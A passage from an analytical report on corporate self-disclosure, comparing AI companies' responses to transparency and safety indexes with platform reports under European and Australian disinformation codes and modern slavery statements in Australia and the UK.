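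The institute relies mostly on public evidence, but it also sends companies a survey on subjects they publish little about. Roughly half the questions concern whistleblowing, meaning how staff can report wrongdoing and what protects them if they do. The rest cover outside testing before release, companies' internal use of their models, and their safety teams and emergency plans. The institute publishes the answers in full, and its report shows which companies did not respond.

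Five of eight companies replied to the survey for the December 2025 edition. Five of nine replied for July 2026, but they were not the same five. The table combines those surveys with the reports for the academics' index. A dash means the researchers did not score the company in that edition.

| Company | Transparency report, 2024 | Transparency report, 2025 | Safety survey, December 2025 edition | Safety survey, July 2026 edition |
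|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | – | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – | No |
| Alibaba | – | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |

The record before the December 2025 edition is less complete. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute said Anthropic and Google DeepMind had become more transparent by completing the survey, which suggests that neither had completed the previous one. According to the July 2026 edition, xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition.

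Only Alibaba and DeepSeek never responded. Anthropic stopped reporting to one group but kept answering the other, and Meta did the opposite in late 2025. Whether a company responds therefore seems to depend on the questionnaire and the timing as well as on how secretive the company is. One missed survey is weak evidence of a company's general attitude to disclosure, but Mistral's two consecutive refusals, to different researchers, are stronger evidence.

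### What a blank answer costs

The institute tells companies that they may skip any question that would be difficult or inconvenient to answer. A blank therefore breaks no rule.

In 2026 the institute asked companies whether each outsider who tested their models before release had financial or governance ties to the company or depended on it commercially. OpenAI replied that the American and British government institutes and METR had no such ties, and listed other testers only as free of governance ties. Google DeepMind replied that it paid its testers but did not make payment depend on their conclusions. Anthropic and Meta left the question blank, although both had said that outsiders tested their models.

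The institute criticised all four companies. It said that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence, and that "other companies" disclosed too little about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment. Anthropic's blank answer did not visibly lower its grade, but the experts considered so much other evidence that nobody outside the panel can tell whether it made a difference.

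OpenAI also gave unflattering answers to other questions. It disclosed that outsiders had finished testing its model only after many of its own staff were using it, and that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Both points reappeared as recommendations to OpenAI in the published index. A company that reads the index may conclude that candid answers give critics material. OpenAI's candour seems to have brought it some criticism but had little effect on its grade. It kept second place, and its overall score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28 between the two editions, on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3.

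xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D when it stopped answering the survey, but the drop can't be attributed to the missing response. Answering the survey is one of 10 indicators in that area, and companies whose participation didn't change also received lower grades. DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, fell just as far, from C- to D-, and Z.ai, which answered both, fell from C- to D. The panel apparently became stricter with several companies or found less to praise.

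Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped most of the whistleblowing section in another way, by choosing "No changes since last year". This is a sensible option in a repeated questionnaire because it takes less effort than rewriting an old answer and saves readers from comparing two texts to learn that nothing is new. But it is only as informative as the earlier answer. Z.ai's reply answered the question but left an old gap in place. In December 2025 the institute had advised the company to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy, and in July 2026 it gave the same advice, having found no clear channel for staff to use.

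The institute also compares some answers with other evidence. Meta answered that it had a comprehensive whistleblower policy for all its personnel, but it does not publish the policy in full. The panel considered the policy reasonable on paper but noted that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. This looks like decoupling that a reader would have missed from Meta's survey answers alone.

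Such comparisons are possible for only some of the answers. The institute says that it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The published responses also contain at least one apparent copying error. One question was whether the company had released the same version of a model that it had tested. The answer published for OpenAI discusses "3.1 Pro", which is a Google model, and repeats Google DeepMind's answer almost word for word, so readers don't know what OpenAI answered.

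### Whether public scores draw out answers

The 2024 edition of the transparency index is the best evidence that companies' regular self-reports stay informative. According to Wan and colleagues, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in that year's reports, and every company scored in both editions published some new information. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new disclosures accounted for about half their points. Companies also set up internal procedures for answering the researchers.

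This does not show that the ranking led companies to disclose more. The researchers published their first ranking in October 2023 and began asking companies for reports when they prepared the second. Some companies may have disclosed more because they were asked, and would have done so without a score. Some of the new answers were easy to give. Several companies clarified, for instance, that they had used no human labour to create training data, which can earn points without revealing much. Others disclosed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used, which is more substantial.

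Participation fell in 2025 even though the researchers again both asked companies for information and ranked them, which suggests that fear of a low score is not enough to keep companies answering. Harder questions can explain lower scores, but they explain a refusal to report only if companies decided that answering had become too much work or too revealing. That is possible, but three editions are too few to distinguish it from a loss of interest in the ranking.

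Wan and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low place in the ranking but see no benefit in a high one. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle. This motive would explain why unravelling stops early, since a company that only wants to avoid last place can stop disclosing once a few others are below it.

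The safety survey is a small test of what follow-up can achieve. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba complete the next survey. Only Meta did. The institute also reported in the December edition that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblower policy soon. By the July 2026 edition, Anthropic had published a policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither case proves that the index caused the change, since Meta had reorganised its AI leadership in the meantime and Anthropic had already promised to publish its policy. But because the institute returned to the same subjects, readers could see within eight months which companies had acted.

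Asking companies directly seems to bring out information, especially the first time. The evidence that repeated scoring keeps companies disclosing it is much weaker. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects they cover, and they suggest that governments consider whether to require it.

### Objections to the indexes

Each indicator in the transparency index is worth one point, so a company gains as much by disclosing its water use as by disclosing how it protects its model from theft. The researchers drew their indicators from published work on AI transparency and had an advisory board and outside AI researchers review the new ones. That makes the choice of indicators less arbitrary, but it doesn't make the two disclosures equally important. The Future of Life Institute avoids fixed weights by letting experts judge what matters most, but readers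 then can't work out why a grade changed. The institute acknowledges a tension between the experts' discretion and consistent grading.

Updating the indicators also makes scores harder to compare between years, as it did with the OECD's questionnaire. A separate score for the unchanged questions would help.

The scores also partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that write their own reports and discuss them at length with the researchers score considerably higher. This is a minor problem for measuring willingness to disclose, which includes effort, but a serious one if readers take the scores as a measure of safety, which they were never meant to be. IBM's score of 95, for example, reflects how well it explained itself. To reduce the disadvantage for companies that sent no report, the researchers searched for their public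 documents, but they could not find information the companies had never published.

The Future of Life Institute claims to grade safety practices, but it admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. A low grade for DeepSeek or Mistral could therefore reflect poor practices, poor disclosure or both. Marking companies down for disclosing little is defensible if they know the rule in advance, because it gives them a reason to disclose more, but the grade then reflects the available evidence and not necessarily the company's practices.

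The scorers may also have interests of their own. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and two of its 10 indicators for information sharing concern cooperation with the institute itself. One is whether a company answered its survey. The other is whether the company endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company might reject that ban for good reasons and still be open about its own safety practices.

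The institute's main safeguard is that outside experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, assign the grades and can give those two indicators as little weight as they like. They don't seem to have given the statement much weight, since Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive had signed it, still received a D for information sharing. But the institute still has some influence over the grades, because it chooses the experts and assembles the evidence they read.

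The academics have ties to the industry too. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the third edition appeared. The team disclosed this and said that it had settled all scores before he started and that a colleague had independently reviewed his work. Readers can partly check this because the researchers publish the companies' transparency reports alongside the scores.

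## Platform reports under the European and Australian disinformation codes

The closest precedent for AI companies' self-reports is the reports that technology companies, including some of the same ones, publish under two voluntary codes on disinformation, one European and one Australian. Unlike the researchers who send questionnaires to AI companies, the public authorities who read these reports have official standing, yet for years they have asked for the same missing data. Europe eventually gave its code legal weight, while the Australian government tried to legislate and failed.

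Both codes cover false or misleading content, whether people spread it deliberately (disinformation) or innocently (misinformation).

### Europe's first code and its successor

The European Commission initiated the first code, which dates from 2018. Mündges and Park (2024) describe it in *But did they really?* as the first set of self-regulatory standards that platforms agreed on. Reviewers soon complained that some commitments were vague, that the code had no measurable objectives, and that nobody independently verified companies' claims.

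In September 2020 the Commission published its assessment of the code's first 12 months. It said the code had increased public scrutiny of platforms, but the quality of the information they disclosed was "still insufficient", according to *Disinformation*, an announcement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation* reported that the code also lacked key performance indicators (KPIs), figures that would show whether a company's policies worked.

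Europe's media regulators assessed the code themselves in 2020. They found its measures too general and wanted companies to be more open about how they were carrying it out, according to extracts in Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Disinformation* reported that they also suggested a "co-regulatory backstop" might be necessary. Under co-regulation, companies negotiate the rules with a regulator instead of setting their own.

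The companies signed a much more detailed code in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. For most measures, a company has to answer set questions in words, supply numbers, or both. Under commitment 27, for example, companies promise to give vetted researchers access to data through an independent body, and have to report how they fund that body and how many research projects received data. The largest platforms and search engines report every six months on a common template, so readers can see what a company has left out, as they partly can with the second version of the Hiroshima form.

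### How the first detailed reports scored

Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published their first reports under the new code in early 2023. Mündges and Park led a team that scored all 859 pages. Two people independently coded each section, measure by measure. They rated each response 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good) and recorded whether the company had left out any required text or numbers. The lead authors settled disagreements between coders.

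| Company | Measures with some text missing | Measures with some numbers missing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |

These percentages overstate how much was missing from the reports. The coders counted text as missing if a company omitted even one relevant aspect of a question, and numbers as missing if the method behind them was unsuitable.

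Many answers did not address the question. When asked about tools that help users think critically, Instagram described a campaign on privacy settings and screen time. Companies often described a policy when asked how they applied it. Meta wrote of its fact-checking labels, "we know this program is working", but gave little evidence.

The numerical indicators made omissions easier to count. One set covers 12 manipulative tactics, such as using fake followers, and companies have to report what they did about each one in each EU country. Microsoft gave figures for four and argued that it could not compute the other eight. But Mündges and Park note that most of those eight are possible on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and that other companies had reported on tactics that Microsoft left out.

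Some of the numbers companies did supply were hard to believe. TikTok reported that 0.0067% of its monthly users were fake accounts, while Meta estimated around 5% for its own platforms, roughly 750 times as high. The two companies may have counted different things, but in that case the figures can't be used to compare platforms, which is why they were collected.

The section on political advertising had the best average score, 2.2, and no missing numbers, but Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of it because they banned such advertising. The coders accepted this reason when they believed it but did not test whether the bans worked. Earlier research had found TikTok's enforcement insufficient. A later study of Meta and TikTok during the 2024 European and German state elections found that platforms that officially ban political advertising carried calls to vote, according to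 GADMO's *CoP Monitor 2024 Published* (2024). A company can therefore give a good reason for skipping a question and still leave readers with a wrong impression of the political advertising on its platform.

Twitter's report failed on every measure. Many sections were empty, and the company seemed to have copied much of the rest from its website. The report was an early sign that Twitter was losing interest in the code, which it left a few months later, in May 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk.

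After leaving the code, Twitter, now called X, was still subject to the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Later in 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under that law, partly over its measures against information manipulation.

### Gaps that lasted from round to round

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) evaluated four companies' reports for January to June 2024. The evaluation was done for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, and covered eight commitments on helping users, researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers checked each service's report for completeness and tried to verify its claims from other sources.

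Of the 32 ratings, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft received eight of the low ratings, although the researchers advise readers to consider the particular risks of its services. One of the high ratings is doubtful, because TikTok's reporting on media literacy is rated high in the study's summary but partial in the detailed chapter.

The two studies used different scales, so their scores can't show whether the reports improved. Their descriptions can still show which gaps persisted.

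| Missing information | Reports published in early 2023 | Reports for January to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether labels and campaigns change what users do | Meta asserted that its labels worked | Mostly figures on how many people saw them, plus a few on cancelled shares from Meta and TikTok |
| Figures for individual EU countries | Scarce | Still often missing, though TikTok reported use of its research tools by country |
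| Researchers' access to data | Some text missing for 83% of measures and some numbers for 89%, the worst of six sections | Governance of access to sensitive data rated low for Google, Meta and Microsoft and partial for TikTok |

The signatories also missed a joint deadline to produce the first "structural indicators" within nine months of signing. These would measure whether the code was reducing disinformation across the EU. By July 2024 the signatories had only a pilot study, in which the company TrustLab searched six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain for terms associated with disinformation and measured how many of the results were false or misleading. Mündges and Park object that people mostly find content through personalised feeds, not searches.

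More precise questions probably drew more information from companies. According to EDMO Ireland's *Major platforms disinformation fight under scrutiny in new CoP Monitor report*, Park said that the 2023 reports showed "great progress" even though companies had left out requested data. Companies still did not complete the form, and the main benefit of the more precise questions was that critics could identify exactly what was missing. In the section on fake accounts and other manipulation, where the template asks for figures on each tactic in each country, 94% of the measures that called for numbers lacked some of them.

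More complete reports did not necessarily come from companies with better practices. Botan and Meyer's team also surveyed 91 experts, including researchers and fact-checkers. TikTok had the best-rated reports, but the experts rated its support for researchers poor and its support for fact-checkers very poor. They rated Meta's support for researchers excellent and its support for fact-checkers good, even though its reports on these subjects earned only partial and low ratings. The experts' familiarity with Meta may explain part of this difference, since 63 of the 103 collaborations they listed were with Meta and only 10 were with TikTok.

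The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2024) made a more serious accusation, that some companies were misrepresenting their current policies in their reports to appear to be meeting their commitments. Its members have a stake in the matter because the code commits platforms to financially sustainable cooperation with fact-checkers, but they are also well placed to know whether that cooperation exists.

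### Australia's regulator and its repeated requests

In December 2019 the Australian government asked digital platforms to write a voluntary code. An industry association, the Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), launched it in February 2021, and eight companies adopted it, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's media regulator, says the government told it to oversee the code and report on it.

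Under the Australian code, each company chooses which of 11 outcomes to commit to. Services with more than a million monthly users in Australia must report every year, while smaller ones need to update their first report only if something material changes. Companies don't have to disclose their user numbers under the code, so readers can't easily tell which ones must report annually.

In all four of its reports on the code, ACMA asked for KPIs, data specific to Australia, and figures that readers could follow from year to year. It stressed the need for a measurement framework in its first report, in June 2021, according to its *Digital platforms announce review of disinformation code* (2022). In its second, in July 2023, it concluded that the companies' reports were "not working to provide transparency", according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports ‘not working’*.

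The table compares ACMA's third report, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), with totals calculated from the summary of its fourth, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation* (2025).

| Request | What ACMA found in 2024 | What ACMA found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KPIs | "No discernible progress" | Still asking for them |
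| Australian data | Every company lacked them for at least three of the outcomes it had chosen | 117 of 170 datasets were specific to Australia |
| Trends over time | Few figures that companies reported consistently | 37 of 170 datasets covered three years or more |

In 2025, only 27 datasets were both specific to Australia and at least three years long. Microsoft supplied 25 of them and Redbubble, an online marketplace, the other two. Google supplied the most datasets, 60, but none of them covered three years, and none of Meta's or TikTok's did either. All three had been reporting since the code began, which was long enough to show a trend.

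In 2024 ACMA listed 47 new Australian figures, of which Google supplied 23, TikTok 12, Meta eight and Microsoft four. But about half concerned a state election or the 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. These figures can't show a trend because the events are over.

Companies sometimes changed what they counted, so their figures could not be compared from year to year. YouTube reported removing about 2,000 Australian videos for misinformation in 2022 and about 20,000 in 2023. The second figure also included videos removed as spam, scams or deceptive practices, so the tenfold rise does not show that YouTube removed more misinformation. Google did not explain why it had merged the categories.

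Other figures contradicted earlier reports. Meta reported that it had removed 180,000 pieces of content from Australian accounts in 2021, and later gave the same number as a worldwide total. TikTok labelled some 2022 figures as Australian when they were most likely global. ACMA found these errors by comparing reports from different years, and accepted that they might not be deliberate.

Outsiders could do much less to check the figures against the platforms themselves. Moonshot, a consultancy ACMA hired to examine its draft measurement framework, concluded that third parties could not feasibly verify companies' data or collect their own. They can still test particular claims. The advocacy group Reset.Tech Australia ran experiments in 2023 and 2024, and its *Functioning or failing* reported "strong discrepancies" with what platforms had stated in their reports.

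### How the companies explained missing and changing data

One major signatory gave only single-year figures, arguing that several years of data would need commentary to put them in context. DIGI's independent reviewer rejected this argument because the reports are meant to provide context and the older figures were already public.

Other explanations were better because they helped readers interpret the numbers, as ACMA had asked. Microsoft linked a large rise in rejected advertisements to new policies across its network. Meta attributed a fall in removals to changes in its health misinformation policy as COVID-19 receded.

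Without KPIs, a number can be ambiguous even when a company explains it. Companies removed less misinformation in Australia in 2024, and some cited advances in their moderation. Fewer removals could mean that less misinformation appeared, that platforms stopped it sooner, or that they made less effort. Readers would have some basis for choosing between these explanations if a company had stated its target beforehand.

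### Australia's reviews and the failed bill

DIGI reviewed the Australian code for the first time in 2022. It changed the threshold from a "serious and imminent" threat of harm to a "serious and credible" one and accommodated smaller companies, according to Gizmodo Australia. But it left the rules on reporting and governance out of the review, which ACMA called a missed opportunity.

The signatories then postponed the second review, saying they first wanted to know what would happen to a draft bill the government had published in June 2023. The bill would have let ACMA demand information from platforms and intervene if the voluntary code failed. ACMA considered the postponement reasonable, but the prospect of a law had delayed a review that could have improved the reporting rules.

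The bill also did little to improve the reports while it was pending. According to ACMA, the descriptive parts of the reports that companies published in May 2024 showed "minimal if any improvement". The bill failed at the end of 2024, which left the industry code as Australia's only instrument on disinformation, as the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) pointed out.

The companies kept reporting after the threat had gone. When they published their next reports in June 2025, DIGI announced in *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025) that platforms were "doubling down" on fighting misinformation. ACMA (2025) found "modest improvements" in most companies' Australian data, but also found that support for fact-checking seemed to be stalling. Fact-checkers' warning labels appeared on more than 9 million pieces of content on Facebook and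 Instagram in 2023, and on about 3 million fewer in 2024. Brookes reports in *Big tech's platform fact checking 'stalling' in Australia* that some companies also stopped giving details of their fact-checking in Australia.

DIGI opened the postponed review on 30 September 2025. The main question in its discussion paper was whether to drop misinformation from the code (UTS, 2025). ACMA had wanted the reporting rules thoroughly reconsidered, but dropping misinformation would leave platforms with less to report on.

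In November 2026 Australia passed a Digital Duty of Care law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global turnover. It replaces a patchwork of online codes, according to *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). That article mentions harms such as hostility towards women and the encouragement of dangerous stunts, but not misinformation, so the law may not give ACMA the data it has been asking for.

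### What the legal backstop changed in Europe

On 1 July 2025 the European code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Companies can still choose whether to sign it and which commitments to accept. But a very large platform can now use its record under the code as evidence that it is meeting its legal duty to reduce risks, and Mündges and Park note that failing to comply may lead to penalties.

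Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok remained signatories but considerably scaled back their commitments as the change approached, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. In a separate report, Democracy Reporting International put the reduction at 31% for commitments on fact-checking, political advertising and support for researchers. All the platforms dropped commitment 27, on researchers' access to data, so they no longer have to answer questions about it. Companies had answered the questions on researchers worse than any others.

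Part of this retreat may matter less than it appears, because the law gives researchers some rights to data. Democracy Reporting International sued X for access to publicly available data under the Digital Services Act, and in May 2025 a court interpreted the right to such data broadly. But commitment 27 also covered personal data that platforms don't make public.

Dropping commitments can also make a company's record look better. Suppose a company answers 51 of 100 measures in full and then withdraws from 31 of the other 49. Its completion rate rises from 51% to 74% (51 of 69), even though it has reported nothing new. Anyone scoring reports under the converted code should therefore keep the abandoned measures in the count.

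The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that companies cut their commitments because those commitments were about to have consequences. Meta and Google were also retreating from fact-checking in Australia, where no such law was coming. Yet the same four companies still subscribed to all 11 outcomes of the Australian code for 2025. Since they faced no prospect of a penalty there, they could do less without changing their commitments. The comparison is imperfect because the Australian outcomes are much broader than the European measures and easier to stay subscribed to.

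There is less evidence on whether the reports improved. The first reports after the conversion cover July to December 2025, according to CADE's *Platforms publish first disinformation reports under DSA-aligned code*. In *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, the fact-checkers' network EFCSN found that platforms still did not fully comply with the fact-checking commitments. It added that some companies that had ignored their commitments for years were now officially abandoning them.

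Formally dropping a commitment is more informative than leaving the answer blank every six months, because readers know that the company no longer promises anything. On the evidence so far, legal backing changed the scope of what companies promised more than the quality of what they reported. X did not rejoin the European code after it gained legal backing. X is also absent from the Australian code, from which it was removed for non-compliance after a complaint by the advocacy group Reset Australia. When ACMA asked platforms in April 2024 how they had handled misinformation about two stabbing attacks in Sydney, 11 companies replied, but X did not.

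The European code's legal backing is indirect, since the law does not require companies to fill in the template. By contrast, the British regulator Ofcom can demand particular data, and in July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million for failing to respond accurately to such a request. Two months later, when ACMA found TikTok's apparently mislabelled figures, it could only describe the error in its own report.

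## Modern slavery statements in Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia and the United Kingdom legally require large companies to publish a statement every year on modern slavery, a term that covers forced labour, debt bondage and similar abuses. Neither country's law lets the authorities fine a company for a poor or missing statement, so they have little more power over these reports than over voluntary ones. The Australian statements are especially useful because researchers compared what companies promised in their first statements with what they reported in their second.

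### What the two laws require

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 covers companies that do business in the country and have a turnover of at least £36 million. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Amendments To The UK Modern Slavery Act*, each must describe the steps it took in the past financial year to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains, or state that it took none. The Act suggests topics, such as staff training and due diligence (finding and addressing risks among suppliers), but companies decide which to include. The government can ask a court to order a company to comply but has no direct power to fine it, according to Mondaq's *The Next Phase Of ESG Reporting?*.

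Readers learn more from a company's admission that it took no steps than from a vague paragraph. But a company that took one small step can legally describe it at length and omit everything else.

Australia modelled its Modern Slavery Act 2018 on the British one, according to Mondaq, and applied it to organisations with annual revenue of at least A$100 million. Each statement must cover six subjects: the company's identity; its structure, operations and supply chains; the risks of slavery in them; what it did about those risks; how it judges whether that worked; and how it consulted related companies. Readers can see which subjects are missing. Under section 16A, the responsible minister can ask a company that has not complied to explain or correct the failure, and can publish its name if it does not comply with the request.

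Naming companies works only if somebody checks the statements. Dinshaw, Nolan and colleagues pointed out in *Broken Promises* (2022) that no regulator monitored compliance and that the public had no list of the companies required to report or of those that had failed to. Readers who could not find a company's statement therefore could not tell whether it had broken the law or was exempt.

### First-year promises and second-year statements

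According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Paper Promises?* (February 2022), the Australian government had predicted that the Act would prompt a business-led "race to the top". For the study, academics and campaigning organisations read the first statements of 102 companies that bought from at least one of four sectors with known problems: clothing from China, rubber gloves from Malaysia, seafood from Thailand, and fruit and vegetables from Australia.

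The group returned to the same companies for *Broken Promises*. By 1 September 2022, only 92 of them had a second statement on the public register. The group gave a score of zero to three more that confirmed they had missed the deadline, and left out the other seven, four of which had given no adequate explanation. The researchers scored each statement on 63 indicators. A second assessor reviewed the scores and a third checked them for consistency, but the study does not report how often the assessors agreed.

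The researchers found 532 promises of future action in the first statements and checked the second statements for evidence that the companies had kept them. They generally counted a promise as fulfilled if the company had made some progress, unless it had promised to complete a clear action or reach a milestone by a certain date. Even under this fairly lenient rule, they judged that companies had not fulfilled about 298 of the promises (56%).

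About a third of the promises were vague or so easy that a company could keep them by carrying on as usual. For example, Sonic Healthcare promised "ongoing engagement with supplier groups", and Uniqlo promised "to further review suppliers". Without such promises, the unfulfilled share rises to 64%. (The study mistakenly calls this a drop.) These figures imply that companies failed to fulfil only about 39% of the vague or easy promises. A company can therefore improve its record by promising less, and AI companies face the same incentive when deciding whether to put dates on their promises.

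The share of companies that set out future steps fell from 89% in their first statements to 78% in their second, and 19% repeated some or all of their earlier promises without reporting any change or action. The researchers classed about 8% of the statements as substantially recycled, meaning that the company had changed little or nothing, or had made only edits that would not have altered its score. A text-similarity measure could miss recycled statements with many such edits.

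### What improved

The share of companies that failed to cover all the compulsory subjects fell from 77% in the first year to 66% in the second. Weak companies dropping out of the sample can't explain the whole improvement, because the second-year figure would have been only 69% if all seven excluded companies had failed. Omissions fell most, from 39% to 22%, for consultation with related companies, which is probably among the easiest subjects to fix. Companies most often failed to explain how they judged whether their actions worked, and 40% still omitted this in the second year.

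The Australian government reviewed every statement and also found an improvement, with non-compliance falling from 41% to 28%. It received 1,727 statements in the first round and 3,429 in the second, so the two figures describe different groups of companies. Dinshaw and colleagues followed the same companies, all in sectors with a lot to report.

| What companies reported | First year | Second year |
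|---|---|---|
| Training for staff and managers | 58% | 83% |
| Internal policies on modern slavery | 75% | 85% |
| How they told suppliers about their policies | 27% | 46% |
| Due diligence on new suppliers | 25% | 26% |
| Responsible purchasing, such as prompt payment | 19% | 20% |
| A dated plan for suppliers to pay a living wage | 2% | 2% |

The average score rose from 37% to 44%. In the Human Rights Law Centre's *New report shows companies failing to act on modern slavery* (2022), Amy Sinclair, one of the researchers, called this "more of a slow crawl" than a race to the top. Most of the improvement was in things a company can do at its head office, while practices that would change how it deals with suppliers barely changed.

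More encouragingly, the share of companies that disclosed actual or alleged cases of modern slavery, and how they had responded, rose from 8% to 14%. Companies have little to gain from volunteering such cases, so these disclosures are probably more useful to readers than descriptions of training courses.

The statements did less well when compared with outside evidence. In the second year, 72% of the clothing companies still did not mention the risk of forced labour among Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, despite years of press coverage. Dinshaw and colleagues accept that the companies may have had political or commercial reasons for this, which means that a company may leave out a risk it knows well.

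The researchers did not check whether companies had done what they described. Ansell, which scored highest of the glove companies, wrote in its 2021 statement that it had finished repaying recruitment fees to its own migrant workers. In August 2022, former workers at Brightway, a Malaysian glove maker, sued Ansell and another buyer, Kimberly-Clark, in an American court. They alleged that Brightway used forced labour and that both buyers knew or should have known. The court had made no findings when *Broken Promises* was published. Readers could not have judged the allegations from Ansell's statement.

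### How much an unmet promise shows

Because the researchers saw only what companies published, they would have counted a kept promise as unfulfilled if the company didn't mention it. If companies reported nine in ten of the promises they kept, the true unfulfilled share would be 51% instead of 56%. If they reported seven in ten, it would be 37%. Companies could have kept two-thirds of their promises only if they left about a third of the kept ones out of their statements. That seems unlikely, since a kept promise is good news and the statement is the obvious place to report it. The true unfulfilled share could also be higher than 56%, because companies could claim progress they had not made.

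Some companies may have promised too much in their first statements, before they knew how difficult the work was. The two rounds of statements covered 2019–20 and 2020–21, when the pandemic made it hard to visit factories. But the most common promises were modest, such as more training, revised policies and contracts, and more contact with suppliers. Many companies also promised to join an outside service to help them monitor suppliers. A company that found this too difficult could have briefly explained the delay.

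The law's six compulsory subjects do not include what became of last year's promises, so a company can drop a promise without comment, and readers can't tell whether it has postponed the work or abandoned it. Adding this as a seventh subject would fix the problem with little extra work for companies. For now, a broken promise is good evidence that a company's first statement was a poor guide to what it did the next year, but weaker evidence that the company was negligent.

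A more hopeful argument is that early reports help companies build capacity, with results that appear later. A company has to write policies and train staff before it can check its suppliers properly, so the uneven progress in the table is roughly what one would expect after two years. Some companies did improve quickly, including the grocery wholesaler Metcash and the retailer Costco, which both moved from the bottom third of the ranking to the top third in a single round. If the argument is right, later statements should be more complete and describe more work with suppliers.

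The later evidence does not clearly support this. *Overdue Diligence* (2026), a report by the Australian anti-slavery organisation Walk Free, found that 66% of statements published in 2025 still missed at least one minimum requirement, the same share as in the earlier study. Walk Free used a different set of statements, so the match does not prove that nothing changed, and companies that had only recently begun to report may have worsened the results. Only 9% of the statements reported no due diligence on supply chains, which gives some support to the capacity argument, but the figure does not measure how thorough the due diligence was. Following the original 102 companies through later rounds would be a better test.

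Dinshaw and colleagues and Walk Free, who produced this evidence, both argue that companies should have a legal duty to carry out due diligence, so they have a reason to emphasise companies' failures. But people in business made a similar complaint. *Australia's Modern Slavery Act*, a study based on a business survey and focus groups in 2022 and 2023, found that all respondents wanted reforms that would lead to action by companies rather than "more cosmetic compliance".

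### Official reviews and proposals for penalties

British critics have focused on the design of the law, which doesn't require statements to cover particular subjects. A researcher therefore can't identify required subjects that a statement lacks, and a company that wrote about training one year can leave it out the next. Mondaq lists three official critics of the framework: an independent review commissioned by the government, a House of Lords committee set up in 2024, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called in 2025 for stronger due diligence requirements. The government has also expressed concern about the quality and consistency of the statements. These criticisms are weaker evidence than a comparison of the same companies' statements would be, so the Australian figures on broken promises may not apply to Britain.

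The British government proposed changes on 30 June 2026 in its Immigration and Asylum Bill. Companies would have to cover six subjects, much as in Australia, and, if they had done nothing about one of them, explain why. Ministers could make regulations to fine organisations that fail to publish a proper statement without a reasonable excuse, up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater. The reforms were not yet in force in November 2026, and the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *Modern slavery compliance* (2026), expected them to take effect in late 2026 or early 2027.

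Australia's proposals are at an earlier stage. Professor John McMillan led the official review of the Act's first three years, which the government presented to parliament in May 2023. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Independent review recommends overhaul of Australia's modern slavery laws*, he acknowledged a widespread view that there was "no hard evidence" that the Act had yet made a meaningful difference to people in modern slavery. This lack of evidence does not prove that the Act failed, and Phillips, Ryan and Harvey (2026) note in *Proposed modern slavery reforms to reshape corporate compliance obligations* that the review also credited it with raising awareness. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, 64% of respondents viewed the reporting regime positively and 21% thought its impact was poor.

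McMillan made 30 recommendations, including penalties for companies that submit no statement. In December 2024 the government accepted 25 of them at least in principle, according to Australia's Attorney-General's Department, but on penalties it agreed only to hold a consultation. In July 2026, more than three years after the review, it announced plans to introduce civil penalties for companies that break their existing reporting duties. The announcement followed a US tariff threat, according to BSS's *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat* (2026). Trade pressure may therefore have influenced the timing more than the quality of the statements did.

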